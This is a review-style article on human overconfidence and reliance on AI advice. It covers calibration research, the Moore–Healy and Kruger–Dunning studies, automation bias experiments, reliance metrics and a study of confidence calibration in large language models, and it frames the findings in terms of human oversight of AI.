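# Human overconfidence and trust in AI judgement: the evidence and what it means for AI risk and oversight

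## How overconfidence and reliance on machines are defined and measured

Overconfidence is the tendency to rate one's own knowledge, performance or judgement more highly than the facts support. Psychologists have studied it for decades. A separate line of research, with roots in aviation and healthcare, examines when people take or ignore advice from machines, and whether they can tell good advice from bad. The two subjects now overlap because people make many decisions with an AI system's answer in front of them, and because many plans for using AI safely include human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or stop the system.

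Participants in debates about AI risk use the same evidence that people misjudge themselves to argue both that people should trust machines more and that they should trust themselves less to supervise machines. Some add that nobody should put much weight on a confident forecast of disaster or of safety. Whether these conclusions follow depends largely on which kind of misjudgement people make.

### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

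A person is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is a mismatch between the two, but the term covers three different errors, which Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished in 2008. Suppose a student got 12 of 20 exam questions right. If she thinks she got 16, she overestimates her performance. If she thinks she beat most of her class but came in the lower half, she overplaces herself. Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is correct, and it can occur without the other two errors. If she guesses that she got 10 and rules out any other score, she underestimates her performance but is still overprecise.

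Confidence can also be too high on average, or it can fail to track who is right and when. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found both problems. Participants tried to tell real product reviews from fake ones written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. They did little better than chance, their average confidence was well above their accuracy, and their confidence had no significant correlation with performance. The missing correlation is probably the worse problem for somebody checking a machine, because doubt prompts a closer look. Psychologists call judgement about one's own thinking metacognition.

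People can learn to match their confidence to their accuracy, at least on narrow tasks. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, picked the one a human had written and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. Those who never learned the right answers made the most errors when they chose 7, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group, who learned the correct answer after deciding, were mostly right when they chose 7. Feedback changed when participants were confident, but average confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups.

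### Reliance, and the experiment that measures it

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from a machine, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes all three from trust because they are behaviours and trust is an attitude. A person may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust one only because it keeps agreeing with them.

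Automation bias means over-relying on a machine because its output has replaced one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, includes two kinds of error. A writer commits an omission error if she leaves a misspelt name in place because the spell-checker did not underline it, and a commission error if she accepts the checker's wrong replacement for a name she had spelt correctly. Usage is looser in practice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat automation bias as more or less the same as over-reliance, and the EU's AI Act also uses the term. The difference matters when reading results, because a count of wrong answers accepted does not show whether people stopped looking for evidence or looked hard and judged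 badly.

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to research on how people use advice from other people; studies with an AI in the advisor's seat multiplied around 2020. A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical:

1. The participant reads a profile of some individual.
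2. The participant makes a yes-or-no prediction about that individual and rates their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's prediction appears with an explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features it highlighted, which shows that they read it.
4. The participant gives a final prediction and a new confidence rating.

Researchers need to record a person's answer before showing them the machine's advice. Otherwise, when the two give the same answer, researchers cannot know whether the person followed the machine or would have said the same anyway. Even with that first answer recorded, cases where the two agreed from the start give no information about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The informative cases are those where they disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is then right, so the person can switch to the right answer, switch to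 the wrong one, keep the right answer, or keep the wrong one.

Where the answer is a number, researchers compute the weight of advice: the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Somebody who guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix, which would make it 2.)

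Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review use the two-step design, but they measure different things. Ten follow what the review calls the traditional view and compare every final answer with the advice, including agreements. Another ten follow an "appropriateness" view and count only disagreements. The remaining two measure whether the machine's influence left the person better or worse off.

The experiments also have some weaknesses. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had a fixed right answer, but much of what people ask a chatbot does not. The standard experiment also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions in its survey of earlier work that this is a known way to reduce over-reliance. Chatbot users have usually not committed to an answer before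 they ask, so the standard experiment may well understate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Two routes from overconfidence to bad reliance

Overconfidence can make people rely on a machine too little or too much, and the same person can do both. People who overrate their own answers will reject good advice because they see no need for it. They will also accept bad advice if they overrate their ability to spot the machine's errors, because they assume they would have noticed any.

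The best-known evidence that people reject advice because they overrate themselves comes from an experiment by He and colleagues, who gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in the two-step design. The AI gave correct advice on four of the first six questions and misleading advice on the other two. Participants then estimated how many of the six they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score accurately. The overestimators finished with 45% of answers correct, the accurate group with 61%, and those who underestimated themselves with 72%, which is better than the AI's 67%.

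The measure of overestimation behind this result is partly circular, because He and colleagues compared people's estimates with their scores *after* advice. Suppose two participants both know little and both guess that they got four right. One takes the AI's good advice and scores four, while the other refuses it and scores two. Only the second counts as an overestimator, though both had the same opinion of themselves. Refusing good advice lowers the score and so creates some of the overestimation that is supposed to explain the refusal. A tutorial in the same study partly tests the explanation. It brought overestimators' self-ratings closer to their real scores, but their switching rose only from 31% to 36%, a change well within chance. The test is imperfect because the tutorial also showed people that the AI made mistakes. Still, the claim that overestimation causes people to refuse advice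 is weaker than the headline numbers suggest.

Evidence that people are overconfident in their ability to check AI output is fragmentary. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI and found that 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of what an AI told them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) tried to compare such confidence with competence. It followed students and staff at a German university who used ChatGPT on mathematical problems, and found a gap of 32.2 percentage points between their confidence in checking and their measured performance. But each wave had only 21 to 36 people, and the study ran no statistical tests. It also measured performance by whether participants got the problem right, which is not quite the same skill as catching someone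 else's mistake.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), Chinese undergraduates answered reasoning questions, consulted ChatGPT for up to three turns, and answered again. Students who consulted it freely accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations and ended up more confident than students who had worked alone. Warren and colleagues measured people's belief that they could catch errors, while Ren measured whether people accepted them, using a different sample on another continent. There is still no demonstration that the people surest of catching errors are the ones who accept the most.

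People can also rely on AI too much or too little without being overconfident in themselves. Ren's students may have thought ChatGPT was more accurate than it was. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task and handing it to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the figure is 70% may hand over too much, while one who believes it is 60% does more by hand than they should. Neither error depends on the worker's opinion of their own ability. The two causes are hard to separate in an experiment. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that overrating oneself and underrating the AI can both lead people to believe wrongly that they are the better judge, and leaves open how much each contributes.

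### One hundred cases

Suppose a machine and a person each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The machine is right on 80, and the person, working alone, is right on 65. The person then sees the machine's outputs and makes the final decisions, accepting 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and rejecting 8 of the 80 right ones. This gives 72 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections, for a total of 76 correct decisions, which is more than the 65 the person got alone but fewer than the 80 they would have got by accepting every output.

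This person accepted 16 of the machine's 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Although that rate suggests they defer too much, they scored 76 and would have scored 80 by deferring every time. They overrode the machine 12 times and were right 4 times, and on a yes-or-no question overriding raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a warning about automation bias leads them to override twice as often, with the same accuracy. They would catch 8 wrong outputs but reject 16 right ones, so their over-reliance rate would fall to 60% and their score to 72.

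The score would improve if the person were better at choosing which outputs to override. If 10 of the original 12 overrides had replaced wrong outputs, the score would have been 88, higher than the person or the machine could score alone.

It takes one more assumption to see what the experiments would make of this person. If the two make their errors independently, and the person never changes an answer the machine agrees with, the 100 cases divide like this:

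| Before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | Keeps the answer | 52 |
| Machine right, person wrong | 28 | Switches on 20, holds out on 8 | 20 |
| Machine wrong, person right | 13 | Switches on 9, holds out on 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 7 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

By the traditional measure, the over-reliance rate is 80%, because the person's final answer matched the machine's wrong answer in 16 of 20 cases. But in 7 of those 16 cases, the person had already made the same mistake unaided. Counting only the cases where the two initially disagreed gives 9 of 13, or 69%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 9 by all 41 disagreements, including those where the machine was right, which gives 22%. Comparing over-reliance rates across studies therefore requires checking the denominators first.

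Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way out of the puzzle. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of ending up with the machine's answer, given that the two disagreed:

γ = Pr(final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's first answer)

Guo and colleagues compare this with the γ of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information. The person in the example switches to the machine's answer in 29 of 41 disagreements, so γ is 71%. Whether that is too high depends on how well the information separates the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. If it doesn't separate them at all, the rational policy is to switch every time, because the machine is right in 28 of the 41 disagreements. The right level is then 100%, and the person is under-relying even though they accepted 80%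 of the wrong outputs. If the information were good enough to settle every disagreement correctly, the right level would be 28 of 41, or 68%, and the score would be 93. The person would then be over-relying by one case. They would miss 17 correct answers, 1 because they switch once too often and 16 because they switch in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these shortfalls reliance loss and discrimination loss, respectively.

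Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more than in the rational benchmark, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss relative to the benchmark came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always accepting its answer.

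These calculations treat every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong in oversight. Guo and colleagues' framework allows for unequal payoffs, which can change whether the person or the machine does better on the 100 cases. Compared with always deferring to the machine, the person stops 4 wrong outputs and rejects 8 right ones. If letting a wrong output through does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the person does better overall, despite getting 76 answers right to the machine's 80.

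## A quiz that separated three kinds of overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Department of Defense, covers early studies that measured overconfidence with general-knowledge questions. In a typical study, a participant decides whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then states a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. After many such questions, the researcher groups the answers by stated confidence (60% to 69%, for instance), works out what share of each group was right, and plots that share against the stated confidence to produce a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated person's curve follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

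Drawing the curve for one person takes many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. On a 100-question test, she could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Most studies therefore pool many people's answers, which hides the differences between individuals.

### The hard-easy effect and the 90% interval

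Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 16 of their own experiments and parts of experiments, in which the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%. Average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. It rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, but less than half as much. People were therefore overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On two tasks that participants could not do at all, telling European children's drawings from Asian children's and predicting share prices three weeks ahead, confidence did not help predict who was right.

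When the answer is a number, researchers ask for a range. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten, but *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the usual figure at about 50%. In a 1969 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students for ranges that would miss the truth only 2% of the time, but the ranges missed 46% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa showed other groups their results and urged them to widen their ranges ("Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"). Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of these groups and from 21% to 9% in a third.

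Lack of information does not fully explain the narrow ranges. Brown, another researcher in the review, gave participants historical data with each of 14 questions, such as eight years of consumer prices for a question about future prices. Their 98% intervals still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest figures they were given as their range.

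### Eighteen quizzes

The absinthe question cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure of their answer also overestimates their chance of being right, and nobody can be too sure that their answer is wrong, because they would choose the other option. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, the 2008 paper by Moore and Healy that named the three kinds, reports that about 74% of studies of overestimation used this kind of question. Moore and Healy's experiment instead asked people about their scores on whole quizzes.

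The 82 participants, whose average age was 24, had answered an advertisement for a study called "Tons o' Trivia" at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, participants used 11 sliders to estimate how likely each score from 0 to 10 was, first for themselves and then for a randomly chosen earlier participant. After the quiz, they made both sets of estimates again. They then marked their own answers and estimated the other person's score one last time.

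Moore and Healy paid for performance and for honest estimates. A participant could earn up to $25 for ranking high on a quiz, and each set of sliders earned an amount in dollars given by

payment = 1 + 2p − (sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

where p is the probability the participant had put on the score that turned out to be true. Certainty earned $2 if right and nothing if wrong, while spreading the probability evenly earned about $1.09 whatever happened. The best policy was to report what one really believed. (For the final payout, Moore and Healy averaged the earnings from five quizzes picked at random.)

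The table gives the averages after participants had taken each quiz but before they knew their scores. The guesses about the other person come from Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter paper on the same experiment. Overplacement is the lead participants believed they had over the other person, minus their actual lead.

| Quiz | Actual score | Guess for self | Guess for other | Overestimation | Overplacement |
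|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. Before seeing a quiz, participants expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start with a general belief that they were better than others.

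Overprecision persisted at every level of difficulty, for people's own scores and for the other person's, before and after the quiz. For each set of sliders, Moore and Healy found the range of scores that came closest to a 90% interval. These ranges were too narrow, covering about three of the 11 possible scores and containing the true score 73% of the time overall. Taking the quiz raised this share from 55% to 86%. People who gave wider ranges also tended to be further off, so they had some sense of how little they knew, though not enough.

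### Why the two errors go in opposite directions

Moore and Healy explain the reversal with a model in which people know their own score imperfectly and other people's scores even less well. A person's score X is the sum of S, the average score on the quiz (which measures how easy it is), and L, that person's own luck or skill relative to others. Having taken the quiz, the person has a gut feeling Y about the score, which differs from the truth by a random error E:

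X = S + L

Y = X + E

Let m be the score the person expected before the quiz, and let v_S, v_L and v_E be the variances of S, L and E, which measure how uncertain each one is. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives these best guesses:

guess for self = m + (Y − m) × (v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

guess for other = m + (Y − m) × v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

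(The formula Moore and Healy print for one's own score is actually the formula for someone else's.) Both fractions are below one, so both guesses lie between the original expectation and the gut feeling. The second fraction is smaller because one's own experience of a quiz helps predict a stranger's score only by indicating how easy the quiz was.

Suppose Ana expects 5 out of 10 on a hard quiz and scores 2. Her gut feeling about her score is accurate, so it is three points below her expectation. If all three variances equal 4, she lowers her guess for herself by 8/12 of that gap, to 3, and her guess for others by 4/12 of it, to 4. She has overestimated her score by a point. If the others also scored 2, she has also underplaced herself by a point.

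On an easy quiz, Ana scores 9. People can usually tell whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, so let the variance of the error fall to 2. The fractions become 8/10 and 4/10, and she guesses 8.2 for herself and 6.6 for others. She has underestimated her score by 0.8 points, and if the others also scored 9, she has overplaced herself by 1.6 points. She reasoned the same way on both quizzes, and each time her guesses stayed too close to 5, with her guess about other people the closest.

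On this account Ana makes no mistake in reasoning, since she cannot do better with the information she has. Only someone with the answer key can see her error. Moore and Healy therefore doubted that practice would remove it, and their participants' guesses about their own scores showed no steady improvement over the 18 rounds. The data also directly support the idea that people rely more on their earlier expectations when they know less. With their own score and the quiz's difficulty held constant, participants who had expected one point more beforehand guessed 0.28 points higher for the other person but only 0.08 points higher for themselves.

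The same pattern can arise without Bayesian reasoning. In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore, Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 people whose guesses about themselves tracked their true scores moderately well and whose guesses about others tracked them poorly. Overestimation and overplacement correlated at +0.25 across individuals, but at −0.98 when averaged at each level of true score. Moore and Healy could accept this, because they do not think people are perfect Bayesians and need only assume that guesses fall between expectation and evidence. Still, it makes the reversal weak evidence about how people think. The hard quizzes were also a lenient test, because the average score was 0.71 out of 10, which left participants very little room to guess too low.

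The model implies that most people can reasonably believe they are better than average. Everyone who scores 9 on the easy quiz has good reason to expect that others scored about 7. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue more generally in *Overconfidence?* that there is nothing wrong with a majority rating itself above the median. But in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) found that 1,016 people's judgements of how they ranked on two cognitive tests did not fit such a Bayesian account. Personality strongly affected the judgements, according to the summary quoted in the blog post *Overconfidence Signals*, and Burks and colleagues favour the explanation that people exaggerate their rank to impress others. Imperfect information probably explains why overplacement reverses on hard tasks, but it doesn't account for all overplacement.

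It has nothing to say about overprecision either, as Moore and Healy acknowledge.

### How much the questions create

If difficulty determines the direction of the error, whoever picks the questions partly determines the result. Across an equal mix of easy, medium and hard quizzes, Moore and Healy's participants overestimated their scores by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. With only hard quizzes, the average would have been 0.79, and with only easy ones, people would have appeared to underrate themselves. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that much of the overconfidence in earlier studies came from this kind of selection, and that it shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a subject people know. Moore and Healy largely agree, reasoning that a random draw includes many easy questions. Some questions also invite the wrong answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the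 example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and point out that good calibration is impossible on a test full of such questions.

How people are asked to express their uncertainty also affects how overconfident they appear. In an experiment from the same 1976 review, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked small groups about 20 unknown quantities. One group had to name values extreme enough that the truth would fall outside them only 2% of the time, but it fell outside them 34% of the time. Another group judged the probability that each quantity exceeded a value the researchers had chosen, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people. The ranges implied by their answers missed the truth only 5% of the time. The researchers' values may have hinted at what was plausible, but the large gap suggests that people are especially bad at producing extreme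 numbers from scratch. Moore and Healy's participants, whose sliders showed every possible score, also did better than people usually do with 90% intervals.

Neither objection makes overprecision disappear. In the literature, Moore and Healy found question formats that reduce it, but none that turn it into underprecision. Krueger and Heck suspect that overprecision is also a statistical by-product, in which case people's 50% intervals should probably be too wide. But Moore and Healy checked intervals from 50% to 80% and found overprecision again, and in most of the older studies fewer than half of the true values fell inside people's 50% intervals. Claims that people overrate their performance or rank need a statement of how hard the task was. It is much safer to generalise that people's intervals are too narrow, though how much too narrow depends heavily on how one asks.

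### Experts

Whether experts are overconfident depends on the kind of overconfidence and on who counts as an expert. *Are experts overconfident?* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2023) reviewed studies from several disciplines, which variously defined experts by experience, scores on knowledge tests, or job title or degree. Experts were overprecise under every definition. Experts defined by experience, job title or degree typically overestimated how often they were right, while results for high scorers were mixed. The few studies of overplacement looked mostly at high scorers and found that they ranked themselves too low.

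Moore and Healy's model predicts that last result. With the variances from Ana's hard quiz, someone who scores 9 when others average 5 would guess 7.7 for their own score and 6.3 for the others' average. They would think they were ahead by about 1.3 points when they were actually ahead by 4.

Experts are about as overprecise as novices because they use their knowledge to narrow their ranges. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for interval estimates about both the IT industry and the university. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than novices', but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. A client who takes an expert's narrow range as a sign of reliability is making a similar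 mistake.

Knowing more lowers overconfidence on questions with right and wrong answers, mainly because it makes the questions easier. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested people on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident on average. *The Overconfidence Game*, a John Templeton Foundation article about the study, attributes this to their getting more answers right. When experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. Similarly, in an experiment in the 1976 review, psychology graduate students got 76% of answers right on both psychology and general knowledge, and were no better calibrated in their own field.

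Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues report, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other. Forecasters who state probabilities every day and see the outcome the next day get far more practice than most experts or anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe. Even so, another study of forecasters found that ranges that should have missed 2% of the time missed 30% of the time.

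### Language models show the same pattern

Large language models can also be overconfident, even though they have no self-image to protect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, tested 11 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where they got 59% right.

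Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's human participants showed a similar pattern, with confidence changing less than accuracy.

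The fault was much smaller in the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the lifespan test, their average confidence was 53.5% and their accuracy 54.2%, and the correlation between confidence and the real probability was 0.94. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.48. Newer reasoning models may do better still, but this is one narrow test, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 responses in which a model answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed a few expressions of doubt. Because they asked for confidence in single answers, they could not separate overestimation from overprecision, a problem Moore had criticised in earlier research on people.

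Michael and colleagues, much like Moore and Healy, attribute the pattern to confidence being only a noisy signal of accuracy. They add that training on human ratings may make the pattern worse if raters prefer a confident tone. Such a model's stated confidence is most inflated on the questions that are hardest for it. Users cannot easily tell which questions those are, because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for an LLM, and vice versa.

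## Kruger and Dunning's tests, and the same kind of test taken with ChatGPT

Moore and Healy varied the difficulty of their quizzes, but any one quiz is also harder for some people than for others. If hard quizzes lead people to overestimate their scores, the people who score worst should overestimate the most, and they do. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, after Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999).

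Kruger and Dunning's own explanation was that doing a task well often takes the same skill as judging whether one has done it well. Someone who does not know a grammar rule will break it and not notice. If this is right, the people least able to check an AI system's work are also the least likely to realise it.

### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were. Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of seven professional comedians, leaving out an eighth whose ratings bore little relation to the others'. Students then guessed their percentile rank, so a guess of 60 meant that a student thought they were better than 60% of Cornell students at recognising what is funny. The bottom quarter's average rank was 12, and their average guess was 58.

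Because humour is partly a matter of taste, the other three tests used questions with definite right answers. Another 45 students answered 20 logic problems from a guide to the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), 84 answered 20 grammar questions, and 140 attempted ten card problems. A card problem might show four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because nothing on the back of the 7 or the B could break the rule.

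After each test, students guessed both their rank and their score:

| Test | Quarter | Actual rank | Guessed rank | Actual score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (out of 20) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (out of 20) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Cards (out of 10) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
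| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

On every test, the bottom quarter of students ranked themselves lower than the top quarter did, although on the logic test the two groups guessed almost the same score. This contradicts the popular version of the effect, in which the least competent people are the most confident.

Kruger and Dunning then tested their explanation in two ways. A few weeks after the grammar test, they invited the bottom and top quarters back to mark five other students' papers. The top quarter's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter's. Afterwards, the top quarter raised their guesses about their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that other students had done about as well as they had. The bottom quarter did not lower theirs after seeing the same range of papers.

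The other test was a training study. After the card problems, half the students spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to solve such problems, while the rest did something unrelated. All of them then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and untrained students 3.5. The trained students' average estimate of their score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students' rose from 5.8 to 6.3. Kruger and Dunning found it paradoxical that the way to make people recognise their incompetence was to make them competent.

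### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

A much duller explanation produces nearly the same table. Suppose that students have only a weak idea of where they stand, and that everybody tends to rate themselves above average. Let the average guess be 65, and let guesses rise by 0.3 points for each point of actual rank:

guessed rank = 65 + 0.3 × (actual rank − 50)

The bottom quarter have an average rank of 12.5, so they guess about 54. The top quarter, at 87.5, guess about 76. When Kruger and Dunning asked students in the card study to rate their general logical ability, the bottom quarter said 55 and the top quarter 76. The assumed inputs also resemble the data. Across the four studies, students' average rating of their own ability ranged from 64 to 71, and the correlation between their ratings and their performance never exceeded 0.4.

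Everyone in this calculation has the same level of insight. The bottom quarter overrate themselves by 41 points because their rank is low and everyone's guess stays near 65. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, illustrate it with height and weight. The shortest people in a group are usually not the lightest, and their weights are closer to the average than their heights are, even when both are measured perfectly.

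Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and gave two answers. The first was that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters' errors equal, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large. With an average guess of 50, regression alone does make each group wrong by 26 points. But raising every guess by 15 points increases the bottom quarter's error to 41 points and reduces the top quarter's to 11, a ratio of 3.7. Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Mueller made this argument in 2002.

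Their second answer was the training study. They reasoned that if low scorers overestimate themselves only because their scores are low, teaching them logic after the test should not change their estimates. But the training in effect gave students the answer key, so their guesses could then track their scores closely. Regression weakens when guesses track scores more closely, so the overestimates would shrink under either explanation. The card problems were also an unusual test. The bottom quarter averaged 0.3 out of 10, which suggests that they kept applying the same wrong rule. McIntosh and Della Sala, who attribute most of the Dunning-Kruger pattern to regression, accept that a person who mistakes a wrong rule for the right one can be overconfident for a psychological reason.

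Another statistical problem is that researchers often use the same test score both to sort people and to measure their error, which McIntosh and Della Sala call double-dipping. Some people in the bottom quarter had bad luck on the day. If they guess their rank from how they usually do, they will seem to overestimate themselves. McIntosh and Della Sala report that the pattern shrinks but does not vanish when researchers avoid double-dipping or correct for it.

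The result of the calculation also depends heavily on the average guess. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge that people who have no idea how to begin a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs, tend if anything to rate themselves below others. Moore and Healy's participants did the same on hard quizzes. If the average guess were 35 instead of 65, the bottom quarter would guess 24 and the top quarter 46. The bottom quarter would be wrong by about 11 points and the top quarter by about 41, so the skilled would seem less aware of their own ability than the unskilled.

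### The dispute since 2020

To find out whether low performers really have worse insight, researchers need to look for a pattern that regression to the mean would not produce by itself. Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two such tests in 2020, in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, using 929 people's measured intelligence and their own ratings of it. First, they fitted a line that predicted the ratings from IQ and checked whether people with lower IQs fell further from it, as they should if their self-knowledge is worse. The correlation between IQ and distance from the line was only −0.05. Second, they checked whether a curve fitted better than a straight line, as it should if ratings track ability less closely at the bottom, and found that it did not.

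Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had converted participants' ratings to IQs. Participants had compared their intelligence with other people's by ticking one of 25 boxes, which Gignac and Zajenkowski converted to IQs from 40 to 160, at five points a box. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thought somebody who ticks box 20 probably means they are in the top fifth or so, which is an IQ of about 112. Under his conversion, each box adds 1.5 points in the middle of the scale and 7.5 at the ends. Stretching a scale unevenly can bend a straight line or change the scatter around it, so the objection could have overturned both results.

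In their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reran the analysis with Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the effect. Hiller had admitted that he was guessing what participants meant by their ticks, and recommended asking for percentiles in future. Gignac and Zajenkowski mention one earlier study that had done this, which also largely failed to support the effect.

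The best evidence on the other side comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar test with 3,515 people and the logic test with 3,543, recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They then compared two models of how people arrive at a guess about their score. In both, as in Moore and Healy's account, a person starts with an expectation about their ability and revises it by Bayes's rule in the light of how each answer seemed to go. The person also has some probability, ε, of being wrong about whether an answer was correct. One model gives everybody the same ε. The other, which puts Kruger and Dunning's explanation into mathematical form, lets ε fall as the score rises:

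ε = ε₀ − α × (share of answers correct)

The second model fitted better on both tests, and with so many participants the difference was far larger than chance would explain. In the best fit for logic, ε fell from 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, for people with no right answers to 35% for people with perfect scores. For grammar, it fell from 45% to 35%. So low scorers appeared to be worse at recognising their errors. But on these estimates even the best performers misjudge about a third of their own answers, so poor insight seems to be more a general problem than one specific to the unskilled.

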